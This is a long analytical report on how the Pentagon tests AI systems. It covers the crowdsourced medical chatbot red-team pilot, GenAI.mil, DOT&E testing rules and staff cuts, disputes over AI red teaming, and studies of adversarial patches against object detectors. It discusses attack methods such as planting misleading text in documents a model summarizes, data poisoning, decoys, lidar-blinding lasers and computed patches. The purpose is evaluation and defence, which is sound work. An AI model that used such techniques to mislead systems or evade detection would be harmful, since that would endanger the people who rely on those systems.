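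According to a Pentagon spokesperson cited in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*, the organizers invited clinicians and analysts who had expressed interest, and participation was voluntary. Participants imitated real situations using fictional cases, which protected patients' privacy. The spokesperson said the team had designed the exercise to minimize selection bias, but did not explain how it did so with volunteers.

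The fictional cases that clinicians invent for an exercise are probably shorter and tidier than real medical records, which contain abbreviations, copied text, contradictions and years of irrelevant history. A model that summarizes invented notes well could still do badly on real ones. A later test on real records with the names removed would help, but it would need much stricter privacy controls.

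It is also unclear how much the participants tried to attack the chatbots. The Pentagon called the exercise red teaming, but it told the clinicians to simulate real-world scenarios. If most of them asked ordinary questions and reported bad answers, the exercise was closer to a reliability test by expert users. Such a test is valuable for a medical tool, since the main danger is probably that it will answer an honest question wrongly. It is less useful for finding out whether an opponent could manipulate the model by planting misleading text in a patient's record for it to summarize.

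The spokesperson said the findings revealed biases that could affect military health care, "such as bias related to demographics". The Pentagon didn't disclose which groups the models treated differently, in which of the two uses, or by how much. That description could cover a model that recommended weaker pain relief for women than for men with the same symptoms, or one that assumed every nurse was female. The bias in pain relief could harm patients directly, and clinicians would need to know about it before they used the tool.

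The Pentagon also declined to name the three models. It said the organizers had masked the models' identities to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous during the evaluation. Hiding the names from participants makes sense, because someone who dislikes a company might judge its model more harshly, but that reason no longer applied once the evaluation was over.

### Why 800 findings is not a failure rate

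The number of findings, 800, depends on how hard people looked. The 200 participants averaged about four findings each, but the Pentagon did not say how many conversations they had, so the models could have failed constantly or hardly ever. The table shows what 800 findings would imply for three invented levels of effort, if each finding came from a separate conversation.

| Conversations per participant | Total conversations | Share with a finding |
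|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 4% |

Even the correct row would describe only the conversations in this exercise. The rate in a clinic could be much lower, because testers looking for faults should find more of them than ordinary users do. It could also be higher if busy clinicians wrote vaguer prompts than the volunteers did.

Ranking models by their number of findings can also be misleading if some models were tested in more conversations than others. Suppose participants recorded 400 findings in 2,000 conversations with one model and 200 findings in 500 conversations with another. The first model would have twice as many findings, but its failure rate would be 20 percent, compared with 40 percent for the second. The Pentagon said the exercise compared three models, but it did not publish a ranking or separate counts for each model.

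Many of the 800 findings could be duplicates. If 50 clinicians each noticed that a model left medication doses out of its summaries, that could count as 50 findings or one. The announcement doesn't say whether the organizers merged such reports. It also doesn't break the findings down by severity, so a clumsy phrase may count as much as a fatal dosing error. The announcement calls the findings "potential", as does the headline of Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, so it is unclear how many were confirmed.

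A human baseline is also missing. Clinicians, too, leave things out when they summarize notes. To decide whether to use a model, the military would need to give people and models the same records and have reviewers score the summaries without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one.

### What became of the datasets and the playbook

The Pentagon promised to produce benchmark datasets for testing future chatbots on the same problems, and a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own crowdsourced tests. There is no public sign that it finished either.

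The datasets mattered more than the findings themselves because they could be used to build benchmarks and test later models. Companies replace their models so often that findings from 2024 are weak evidence about the ones in use in late 2026. To turn a finding into a benchmark, the organizers would keep the prompt, have clinicians write down what a good answer must contain, and score each new model's answer against those requirements.

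The organizers would have to choose the benchmark's prompts carefully. Suppose two models each fail 20 percent of prompts, but their failures are unrelated. If the benchmark consists only of prompts that the first model failed, the first model scores zero and the second scores about 80 percent, although they are equally good. A new vendor's product would look much better than the tested models simply because of how the organizers chose the prompts. Including prompts that caused no trouble, and running every model again from scratch, would largely solve this.

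In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argued that the Pentagon still lacked standardized AI safety benchmarks and that its pilots were too ad hoc. It proposed that the CDAO set up a central repository of benchmarks. The memo argued for more funding and may have been written without knowledge of unreleased datasets. The Pentagon would also have good reason to keep a benchmark private, since a company that saw the questions could train its model on them.

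The playbook's apparent absence is harder to explain, since a guide for running tests has less reason to be secret, though the CDAO may have circulated it internally. As of August 2026, the CDAO's *AI Assurance* page contained only the words "Coming Soon". Its *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page offers other downloads, including a lexicon and a toolkit for generative AI. The toolkit gives project leaders useful assessments to carry out on their own systems, but it is not a guide to recruiting outsiders to test them.

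There is also no evidence of further rounds. When the CDAO launched the cash contest, it said a second bias bounty would soon follow. As of June 2026, DefenseScoop's *ai bias bounty* page, which collects its stories on the subject, listed nothing after January 2024. The medical pilot may have taken the second bounty's place, but it had a different design and the Pentagon mentioned no prizes. In January 2025, officials told DefenseScoop that they were planning new programs and partnerships.

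Matthew Johnson led the medical pilot. Eight months after its results came out, his slides, *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), still listed crowdsourcing as one of three approaches to checking AI, alongside automation and drawing on several disciplines, but mentioned neither a new round nor the playbook. By then, after a shakeup at the CDAO, outside experts were asking whether the office had kept any staff who worked on responsible AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. The program probably lost momentum after two pilots, but nobody has announced its end.

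### How the Pentagon tested the chatbots on GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its more than three million troops, civilian employees and contractors access to chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. By July 2026 the site had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on August 31.

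*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three chatbots have clearance at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's authorization for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance concerns whether a system protects what users type into it, so a chatbot could meet the standard and still favor men for officer training. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026) says ChatGPT's arrival followed "months of security testing", which may have covered more than data protection.

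In its launch announcement, the CDAO said Gemini's answers are reliable because the software looks up relevant documents and checks Google Search, which "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented facts. Looking things up probably does reduce such errors, but supporting that claim requires error rates with and without the feature. It would also do little about bias in how a chatbot ranks a list of people.

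DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's February 2026 press release announcing that ChatGPT was coming did not address data leaks or factual errors. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised capabilities "built to the highest standards", but that sentence did not specify the standards.

In a letter to the secretary of defense, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited *Wall Street Journal* reports that the National Security Agency had conducted a classified review of Grok and found security concerns particular to it. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said that tests showed it was more susceptible to data poisoning than other models. According to the same reporting, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had warned about Grok in internal memos and resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought. Warren asked whether the department had put Grok through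 any test and evaluation process. Her letter was about Grok's use on classified systems and predates the version on GenAI.mil by five months, so xAI may have fixed some of the problems.

There appear to be no public red-team results for the three GenAI.mil chatbots, or public evidence that the Pentagon tested them on questions from the medical pilot, though it may have done both kinds of testing privately. The lack of public results matters because the site's intended uses are close to what the crowds tested. The Pentagon recommends ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and choosing names from a roster is an ordinary administrative task.

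### What a crowd adds

The best argument for using a crowd is that different people try different things. If only one tester in 50 would think of the question that exposes a certain flaw, a team of five has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, while a crowd of 200 has a 98 percent chance.

Testers' knowledge of the work helps as much as their number. A military doctor can tell that a summary left out the blast exposure that explains a soldier's headaches, which a software engineer might miss. The Pentagon also doesn't have enough specialists to do all this testing. Johnson's slides list gaps in the assurance workforce among the reasons for the CDAO's approach.

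*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for testing by the public. It argues that a developer's own red team may be too uniform and may look mainly for harms the developer has already defined, while general lists of harms fit particular settings badly. The paper describes three exercises from late 2024, all organized by Humane Intelligence. In one, run with NIST, 457 people enrolled to attack three language models, for example by getting a meal planner to give dangerous food advice. For another, the organizers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person at a security conference. The third covered nine countries and languages, and Singapore's government is using the data to develop new tests.

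These exercises show that organizers can recruit a large crowd, and the Singapore project did what the Pentagon said it would do with its medical findings. They are weaker evidence that crowds find more than experts. Kennedy and colleagues describe the designs in detail but don't report success rates or compare the crowds with a small professional team working on the same models for the same number of hours. Several of them work at Humane Intelligence, so they have an interest in the method.

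Public testing may also be worthwhile for what it teaches the testers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) discusses it partly as a way to make people aware of how generative AI can fail. Two hundred military clinicians who have watched a chatbot give bad medical advice will probably check its answers more carefully. A survey before and after the exercise could capture that benefit, which a count of findings does not.

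#### Volunteers and judges

A large crowd may still lack variety. Both Pentagon pilots relied on people who came forward, and the cash contest filled its final round with the fastest qualifiers. The contest required no coding, yet a GitHub employee with a background in security research won it. If only submarine medics would notice a certain flaw and none volunteer, another 200 participants won't help find it. Organizers can reduce the problem by listing the jobs and patient groups that matter, inviting people from each, and reporting who took part.

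Uneven judging is easier to fix, and organizers could measure it with little extra work. Two judges would rate the same sample of findings without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose each accepts half of 100 findings and they agree on 70. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so they reached 20 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, which is a Cohen's kappa of 40 percent. With a score that low, the organizers should rewrite their rules before paying anyone. securingdev's experience suggests that agreement among the bounty's judges might have been low, especially on stereotypes.

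#### Estimating what the crowd missed

Kennedy and colleagues say the main aim of red teaming is coverage, meaning a complete view of the ways a system can do harm. A list of findings does not directly show what the testers missed. Duplicate findings contain information about this, but organizers usually throw them away.

Biologists use the same trick to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the organizers split a crowd into two groups that don't communicate. One group finds 40 distinct flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second group rediscovered half of the first group's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all the flaws there are. The total is then about

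40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The two groups together found 70 flaws, so about 30 remain undiscovered. If the groups had found only five flaws in common, the estimated total would be 400, and they would have missed most of them.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both groups will find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. It also can't count flaws that nobody in the crowd would recognize. The result is therefore best treated as a minimum, but even a minimum would be more useful to a hospital commander than the number 800. The organizers of the medical pilot could still calculate this minimum if they kept a record of who reported what.

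## What official test guidance requires and test reports disclose

The Pentagon's AI office ran its chatbot pilots by choice and could stop after two without breaking any rule. Major weapons, by contrast, must undergo official testing, which has written requirements, an independent test office and a public annual report. The requirements and reports show that the Pentagon has had binding procedures for testing AI since December 2024 and that its testers have begun preparing to attack AI systems, but they contain almost no results.

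### Rules and advice

Department of Defense (DoD) instructions and manuals bind the officials they cover, while guidebooks only advise them. The main rule for AI is *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage a weapon does. The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, along with *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), a general instruction on both kinds of testing, and *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), which covers realistic survivability testing.

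All three came from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which approves the armed forces' test plans and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether new systems work.

The February 2025 guidebook on AI covers the earlier, developmental stage. The Department of Defense describes it as "consensus-based guidance" for government test teams, so a program manager breaks no rule by skipping the red-teaming techniques it recommends for finding a model's worst failures. The CDAO's frameworks for planning AI tests, which the guidebook summarizes, are also advisory. Their four parts cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and operational testing. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems.

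DOT&E enforces the binding rules. Before approving a test plan, the office checks whether the plan will assess the system's survivability against all relevant threats. From October 2024 to September 2025, it approved 87 test plans and 28 broader strategies and rejected at most two documents, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But it often attached conditions to its approvals. One common reason was that a plan didn't cover the full range of non-kinetic threats, such as hacking and jamming, so a program can be approved with a known gap in how it will test against attacks.

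The usual threat categories may also leave out some attacks on AI. When DOT&E compares how often testers use different non-kinetic threats, it lists cyberattacks, electromagnetic attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A printed pattern that fools a camera fits none of these categories, so a test plan could cover them all and still omit the attacks that laboratories have studied most.

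### Testing from the first data set onward

According to the guidebook, brittleness is one reason testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. A model's outputs also depend on its training data in complicated ways, and developers change these systems quickly. These problems make it risky to generalize from one test to other conditions or to the next version.

The guidebook's main remedy is to involve testers throughout development. For the truck-spotting drone, that could mean checking the training pictures for poisoned examples before anyone trains on them. Once the developers had a model, testers with full access to it would search for small changes that hide a truck. After engineers installed the model in the drone, testers would try nets and dummy trucks. Finally, a red team would attack a flying drone and its crew. Poisoned examples are easier to find in a folder of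 pictures than in a finished model. Only the last test could show whether the crew notices the model's mistakes.

Frequent updates make it hard to keep red-team results current. If a supplier releases a new version every two weeks and a red-team test takes six weeks from planning to report, three newer versions will be out by the time anyone reads the results. Testers can automatically rerun old attacks on each version, which would catch a weakness that comes back but could miss one that the update created. A program therefore needs both these quick checks and occasional new attacks.

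The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to complement physical tests. For a small enough model, an analyst might prove that no change of up to 2 percent in each pixel's brightness can hide a particular truck. A red team can't establish this by failing to find such a change. But the proof covers only the kind of change that the analyst specified, so it wouldn't rule out other ways of evading detection, such as two Marines hiding in a cardboard box.

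The Department of Defense left generative AI for later releases of the guidebook, along with a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which sequences of choices achieve a goal. Ten months later, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil. The CDAO's toolkit for generative AI covers some of the same topics, but it is also advisory.

### How testers attack ordinary software

Operational testers already follow a sequence when testing systems against cyberattacks. They first do a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, working openly with the people who run the system to find as many weaknesses as they can. They then do an adversarial assessment, in which a red team plays the enemy while a military unit tries to carry out its mission. The Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile went through the cooperative assessment in May 2025, and DOT&E expected the adversarial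 one by the end of that year.

Developmental cyber tests come before operational ones, and the Pentagon's developmental test office, DTE&A, tells programs to use the developmental results when they plan operational cyber tests. The Pentagon has since issued a manual on developmental cyber testing, as Jamison (2026) reported in March in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*. Guidance on cyber testing of AI-enabled systems was being added to this older system as a separate online appendix, which a July 2025 briefing from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information center, listed as due that August.

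The two-step sequence would suit attacks on AI. The cooperative step resembles white-box testing, and the adversarial step can limit the attackers to what an enemy would plausibly know. Suppose testers with full access find 12 ways to hide a truck from the drone, and a red team without that access gets three of them to work in the field. The program should fix those three first but keep track of the other nine, since an enemy who captures a drone may discover them.

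Repairs are harder to check in AI than in ordinary software. If a hack worked every time before a patch and fails afterwards, the patch probably worked. But a disguise might fool a detector only 30 percent of the time. A single detection after retraining would then prove little, because the old detector would have caught the disguise 70 percent of the time. The old detector would catch it nine times in a row only about 4 percent of the time (0.7^9), so testers need about nine detections in a row before they can rule out luck, and those trials cover only one disguise.

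AI testers also have fewer established methods to draw on than cyber testers, who have years of experience with red teams and standard assessments. DTE&A's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". AI testers often have to develop a method while they run the test.

### AI in the 2025 test report

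DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program sends red teams against military networks during exercises and other events. Its table for fiscal year 2025 adds up to 72 events and campaigns. One was an assessment of AI and machine learning, and six were for the Joint Fires Network, which helps commanders coordinate strikes.

The AI assessment was probably an October 2024 event at a Navy warfare center in Crane, Indiana. Participants paired "red" and "blue" AI capabilities to help the Pentagon learn how to evaluate the cybersecurity of AI. DOT&E does not report which systems took part or whether any attack succeeded. The program also hosted three working groups on methods and tools, including tools for red teams that attack AI. The CDAO, DARPA and US Indo-Pacific Command were among the organizations that wanted the program's help with AI assessments in fiscal 2026.

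Some of the AI described elsewhere in the annual report is intended to help the testers. One tool summarizes intelligence documents, and another is meant to find vulnerabilities in software. Counting the report's mentions of AI would therefore greatly overstate how much AI the office tests. The table lists four activities in which AI, autonomy or target recognition was part of what people were testing or preparing to test.

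| Activity | Attack or deception | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| AI event at Crane | "Red" AI capabilities paired with "blue" ones | None |
| Army autonomous transport vehicle | Lasers that interfere with its lidar | None; DOT&E described the tests as upcoming |
| T-REX technology demonstration | Inflatable decoys | None |
| Language models that summarize staff documents | None described | None |

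The plan for the transport vehicle is the most specific. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a chapter on threat intelligence, describes how the office helped find a way to imitate enemy lasers that would degrade the vehicle's lidar. This is close to what DARPA wants to do in SABER, but it is part of an Army vehicle's own test program.

A laser test could show that the vehicle stops or crashes without revealing much about its AI, because any vehicle that depends on lidar will have trouble if its lidar goes blind. To learn about the AI, testers would have to record what the software did with the bad data. It might respond well by slowing down and switching to cameras, or it might dangerously treat a blank patch as open ground.

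The decoys at T-REX are harder to interpret. DOT&E's Center for Countermeasures provided them so that participants could practice visually identifying and recognizing targets. The event included a contest for first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by watching video, so the decoys may have tested pilots rather than AI models. They may also have simply stood in for real vehicles, as the inflatable tank did in Scarlet Dragon. DOT&E does not report how many decoys anyone correctly rejected.

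The language-model project developed procedures to help headquarters staff save time without losing accuracy when they use the models to summarize documents. The team watched staff use a draft of the procedures and then ran a field test. This was a sensible test of reliability, but DOT&E describes no attempt to mislead the models. As with the medical chatbots, an enemy could plant misleading text in the documents, so an adversarial test would be a natural next step.

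Outside these four activities, DOT&E's threat-intelligence staff studied 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and produced 19 reports, partly on how to test such systems. They collected the findings in a compendium for testers and intelligence agencies. The Army is also building tools for attacking AI so it can test its own models against realistic threats, according to a budget description reproduced by HigherGov.

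DOT&E had 173 systems under oversight at the end of September 2025. The public list includes the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, but has no entry named Maven, the military's main AI targeting software. Unless DOT&E is reviewing Maven under another name or as part of a larger system, the software is outside the oversight of the military's most independent testers.

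#### Limits on the red teams

The Cyber Assessment Program's experience suggests that it is difficult to attack AI properly during exercises. Commanders allowed controlled, low-impact cyberattacks but were cautious about any that might disrupt training. An attack that quietly corrupted a targeting model could waste a week of an expensive exercise, so commanders would have good reason to refuse it. It might be better for testers to attack a copy of the system, or to run the attack in a separate event after the exercise.

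The program also reported that red teams were finding it harder to break into networks and stay there. This could mean that defenses had improved, that the red teams had fallen behind, or both. DOT&E concluded that the teams needed more resources. A system that withstands an under-equipped red team may still be vulnerable to a better-equipped enemy.

### What the office withholds

DOT&E often publishes what a test involved but puts the results of attacks in a classified report. Its entry on the Next Generation Jammer, which Navy aircraft carry to disrupt enemy radars, reports that the new system works at least as well as the old one but isn't reliable enough. The entry also discloses that testers assessed the jammer's resistance to cyberattack, but not what they found. If the office treats AI the same way, the public will seldom see a success rate for an attack on a model, even when the test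 is good.

In March 2025, DOT&E completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee called *Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability*. It may be the most relevant document on this subject, but it isn't public. Judging by the title, it probably describes how the Pentagon tests AI against attack, or explains why it can't. DOT&E's annual report gives only the title and date.

Lists of test plans don't reveal much either. None of the 87 plans that DOT&E approved in fiscal 2025 mentions AI in its title, but three are listed only as classified plans, and a model can be part of a radar or an aircraft whose name doesn't mention AI. The lists are good evidence that a test plan existed and that the office approved it, but they don't cover how hard the red team tried or what it knew about the model.

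DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for enough movable replicas of enemy air-defense vehicles, complete with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that enemy crews use. Presumably, the test ranges don't have enough of them yet. Without such replicas, testers can't measure how often an AI model mistakes a decoy for a launcher or misses a launcher under a net.

DOT&E also wants more people for its cyber red teams and more expertise in using AI for attack and defense. It says evaluators need skills in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems. They would need those skills to produce error rates, which are missing from public accounts of the Maven exercises.

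Range limits can also force testers to run the hardest part of a test in a simulator. The Navy's anti-ship missile uses its own sensors to find its target, and DOT&E reported that live test shots had so far taken place in benign conditions, while simulations provided more realistic ones. A March 2025 test, in which aircraft fired seven missiles at a moving target, was more demanding than earlier ones. DOT&E doesn't call the missile AI-enabled, but relying on simulation in this way would be risky for a model that recognizes ships from images. In the laboratory experiments on camouflaged cars, switching to a more realistic simulator weakened one attack and strengthened another.

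The shortages predate the 2025 cuts to the office. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 listed the manual on AI among five that the office expected to publish soon. That year's annual report found that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). The office hoped the new manuals would help. They supplied the missing procedures, but a year later DOT&E was still asking for people and equipment to carry them out.

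### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff by more than half. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, reports that 99 programs then came off the office's oversight list and that the lost work included operational testing of the Army's new rifle. POGO notes that Congress created the office in 1983 after embarrassing weapons failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat. Congress wanted someone other than a weapon's sponsors to judge whether it worked.

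The figure of 99 probably overstates the loss somewhat. DOT&E says it reviewed the list against set criteria, merged some entries, and kept some programs under live-fire oversight while dropping their operational oversight. The rifle program was still on the list in September 2025. But dropping operational oversight can be a real loss. In July 2025 DOT&E dropped it for the Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, a Navy anti-ship missile, and will no longer independently judge the missile's effectiveness or its resistance to cyberattack. The Navy still plans to finish operational testing in fiscal 2027.

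The office published 28 evaluations of individual systems in fiscal 2025. Only five are dated after May, and none came out in August or September. The rate fell from almost three a month before the cuts to 1.25 a month after them. The timing fits the critics' argument, though test schedules vary and reports may normally cluster earlier in the year. The same months of previous years would make a better comparison.

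The office's other figures can't settle the matter. DOT&E judged 16 of 26 tests fully adequate, which it calls comparable to the previous nine years. But the armed forces had probably planned most of those tests before May 2025. Programs that leave the list also no longer count, so the adequacy score would rise if the office dropped those with the weakest tests.

The results for the systems themselves are also too few to show a trend.

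| Judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years | Chance of a result at least this far from the old rate, in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) | About 1 in 5 |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) | About 1 in 8 |

The last column assumes that the old rate still applied and that the systems were independent. Luck or a different mix of systems could easily explain both changes. Neither row is good evidence about the quality of testing, although a critic of the cuts could cite the first and a defender the second.

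### Speed and independence

The department argues that traditional testing is too slow for software because separate rounds by the contractor, developmental testers and operational testers can repeat the same work and find problems late. Under Hegseth's acquisition strategy, DOT&E is supposed to combine these rounds, avoid redundancy and use data from a system's whole life, including the contractor's tests. DOT&E argues that early testing finds faults while they are cheaper and easier to fix.

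DOT&E found that the armed forces' test agencies couldn't keep up with constant changes to the military's main cyber-operations software, so the services kept fielding capabilities "with insufficient testing". Using a faster approach on the Joint Fires Network, DOT&E completed six assessments in fiscal 2025 that identified potential weaknesses early enough for developers to start fixing them. The office also runs "purple team" events, in which red teams and defenders work together and system owners make fixes almost immediately.

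These successes support faster testing, but they are a poor argument for a smaller test office, since they came from that office's own program. Quick feedback requires people who can attack a system repeatedly as it changes. Keeping up with a model that is updated every two weeks is harder with fewer independent testers.

Sharing data can also weaken independence if the contractor chooses the attacks. Suppose a contractor tests a vehicle detector with 20 camouflage patterns and the detector resists 19. This result may overstate how well the detector resists unfamiliar patterns, because the contractor may have trained it on similar ones. DOT&E could use the contractor's results as a baseline and have its own team design patterns that the developers have never seen. This would avoid most of the repeated work and keep the most important part of the test independent.

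Changes elsewhere in the Pentagon make DOT&E's independence more important. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its head of research and engineering, whose organization already included the developmental test office that published the AI guidebook. This could help testers get involved early, as the guidebook recommends. But the same official now oversees both the office that promotes AI and the office that advises on its developmental testing, and in 2026 the Pentagon began a drive to remove barriers to deploying AI. A program manager under pressure to field a model quickly may well see a red-team test as one of those barriers, especially since the guidebook only recommends it.

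DOT&E is outside that chain of command and can report a bad result directly to Congress, but only for systems that it still oversees and has the staff to examine. The office plans to study how the recent workforce cuts affect testing, including which emerging-technology skills testers lack.

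## Disputes over how AI red teams should work

Specialists disagree about what kind of work AI red teaming is, and the answer affects which skills testers lack. They also disagree about whether anyone can fix what a red team finds, how much of a system it should attack, who should employ it, and who should see its reports. Most of the evidence is arguments by people who work in the field, few of whom have measured whether their preferred approach finds more problems.

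### A branch of cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialized form of cyber red teaming. Three of them work at the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Cyber teams have spent decades learning how to attack important systems safely, so Sinha and colleagues think extending those teams' methods to AI would be faster and cheaper than starting again.

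Under those methods, a team first picks a realistic adversary and writes down its goals, resources and usual methods of attack. The team then imitates it, starting with the easy attacks. Before the test, the team and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement covering what is off limits, who gets the report and what legal protection the attackers have. The team also uses shared tools so others can repeat an attack on the next version. Sinha and colleagues complain that most tools for attacking AI are research code that nobody maintains regularly.

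Proponents of combining cyber and AI red teams support their case with a review of published work. None of its 69 papers on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported agreeing on terms with the system's owner, scanning for weaknesses or breaking in by ordinary hacking. This is good evidence that the two groups of researchers work separately. It is weaker evidence about armed forces, whose red teams rarely publish, and it doesn't show that a combined team would find more weaknesses.

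Sinha and colleagues propose adding AI experts to cyber teams. The hardest objection for an army is that many attacks on military AI require neither hacking nor mathematics. Placing an inflatable howitzer where a scout will think it is real, or hanging a net that hides a warm engine, takes skill in camouflage and fieldcraft, which the proposal wouldn't supply.

Cyber teams may lack AI skills too. In AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, Bastian, who later became SABER's manager, said the office that usually does the Army's red teaming had never done it "from a counter-AI perspective". He thought developing the necessary skills and tools might take another couple of years. In April 2026, the head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the Army was still at a "very nascent stage" of learning to defend the AI it uses, according to Axios'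 *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

These are reasons to change who is on the team but not the method it uses. An enemy with inflatable howitzers is realistic, so a team imitating one needs someone who can use them. Sinha and colleagues already advise teams to consult chemists or psychologists about risks in those fields, and consulting camouflage specialists would fit that advice.

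A direct comparison could show how much the specialists add. Three teams would attack the same system for the same number of days: a cyber team, a cyber team with AI researchers, and a cyber team with both AI researchers and camouflage specialists. Evaluators would count the distinct failures that could change a mission's outcome. If the third team found few failures that the others had missed, the objection would be weak. DARPA's *SABER Proposer Day Presentation* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for SABER's mixed team, but that comparison wouldn't isolate the value of any one skill.

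### Retraining on a known trick

Sinha and colleagues also say that many AI weaknesses have no patch. A flaw in ordinary software is often one specific mistake, such as a missing check on what users type, and a small code change fixes it. But when a detector misses a patterned truck, its many parameters produce the error together, so developers usually add pictures of the truck to the training data and retrain the model. An attacker can then look for a different pattern.

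In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested how this contest develops. They computed a patch that hid people from a detector, retrained the detector on images containing the patch, computed a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated the cycle. As a control, they pasted plain gray squares over people, which lowered average precision (AP) from 0.59 to 0.52. When each retraining used only the newest patch, the computed patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average across all rounds.

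In another version, the researchers retrained the detector on three patches per round but left out those from earlier rounds. Each retrained detector then handled the previous round's patches worse than its predecessor had. Keeping all the old patches in the training data solved that problem, but newer patches still impaired detection somewhat. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute on one desktop computer.

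The researchers gave the attacker full access to every retrained detector and added the patches to the images digitally. An enemy who had only an older version of the detector, taken from a drone captured last year, would have a harder time.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested 11 defenses, many of which look for a patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. Training defenses on a varied collection of patches raised AP50 by about 15 points on average. The benefit extended to attacks missing from the training data, so the defenses seem to learn something more general than how to counter known patches. But attackers who designed their patches around a defense could often get past it.

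Three of the defenses had nearly the same average score against patches that hide people, but their worst results differed widely.

| Defense | Average AP50 under attack | Lowest AP50 under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 seconds |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 seconds |

Without any defense, the average was 30.7 percent. The lowest score matters most against an opponent who can choose the patch. PAD is far too slow for live video.

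Scharre told Task & Purpose that there will "always be these edge cases" and that an adversary can always evolve. The experiments support a weaker claim, that retraining helps against the known trick and some similar ones, but an attacker who can study the retrained version will often find another.

A good retest would measure each of these effects separately. The figures here are invented.

| What the red team tries | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining |
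|---|---|---|
| The original disguise | 20% | 90% |
| Close variants of it | 25% | 65% |
| New disguises, made after studying the current detector | 20% | 30% |
| No disguise | 85% | 84% |

A program that repeated only the original attack would report a great success. In this example, however, the developers have blocked one trick, and the general weakness remains. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording the general weakness separately from each trick that exploits it, as cybersecurity specialists already do. If the figure in the third row also rose to 80 or 90 percent, and stayed there after the red team had spent weeks on new disguises, the claim that such weaknesses can't be patched would be wrong for that detector.

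### Living with an unfixed weakness

Ordinary computing also has a few unpatchable weaknesses. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so companies block the known ways of exploiting it, make attacks harder, and add other defenses.

A commander can do something similar by restricting how soldiers use the system, adding a check, or accepting the risk. Suppose a painted pattern hides trucks from a drone's camera 60 percent of the time. If a thermal camera finds 70 percent of the trucks the first camera misses, 18 percent escape both. But the second camera will also raise false alarms, and the enemy may respond with a net that hides heat. The commander could instead use the drone only to suggest where patrols should look, not to declare a road clear. That avoids a dangerous error but makes the drone less useful. Accepting the risk can be reasonable if the alternative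 is a tired soldier with binoculars who would miss even more.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) also proposes keeping attackers away from the model's data and stopping them from querying it. This should slow down anyone trying to compute a pattern that fools the model, but it would not have stopped the Marines, who used a box and needed no access to the model or its data.

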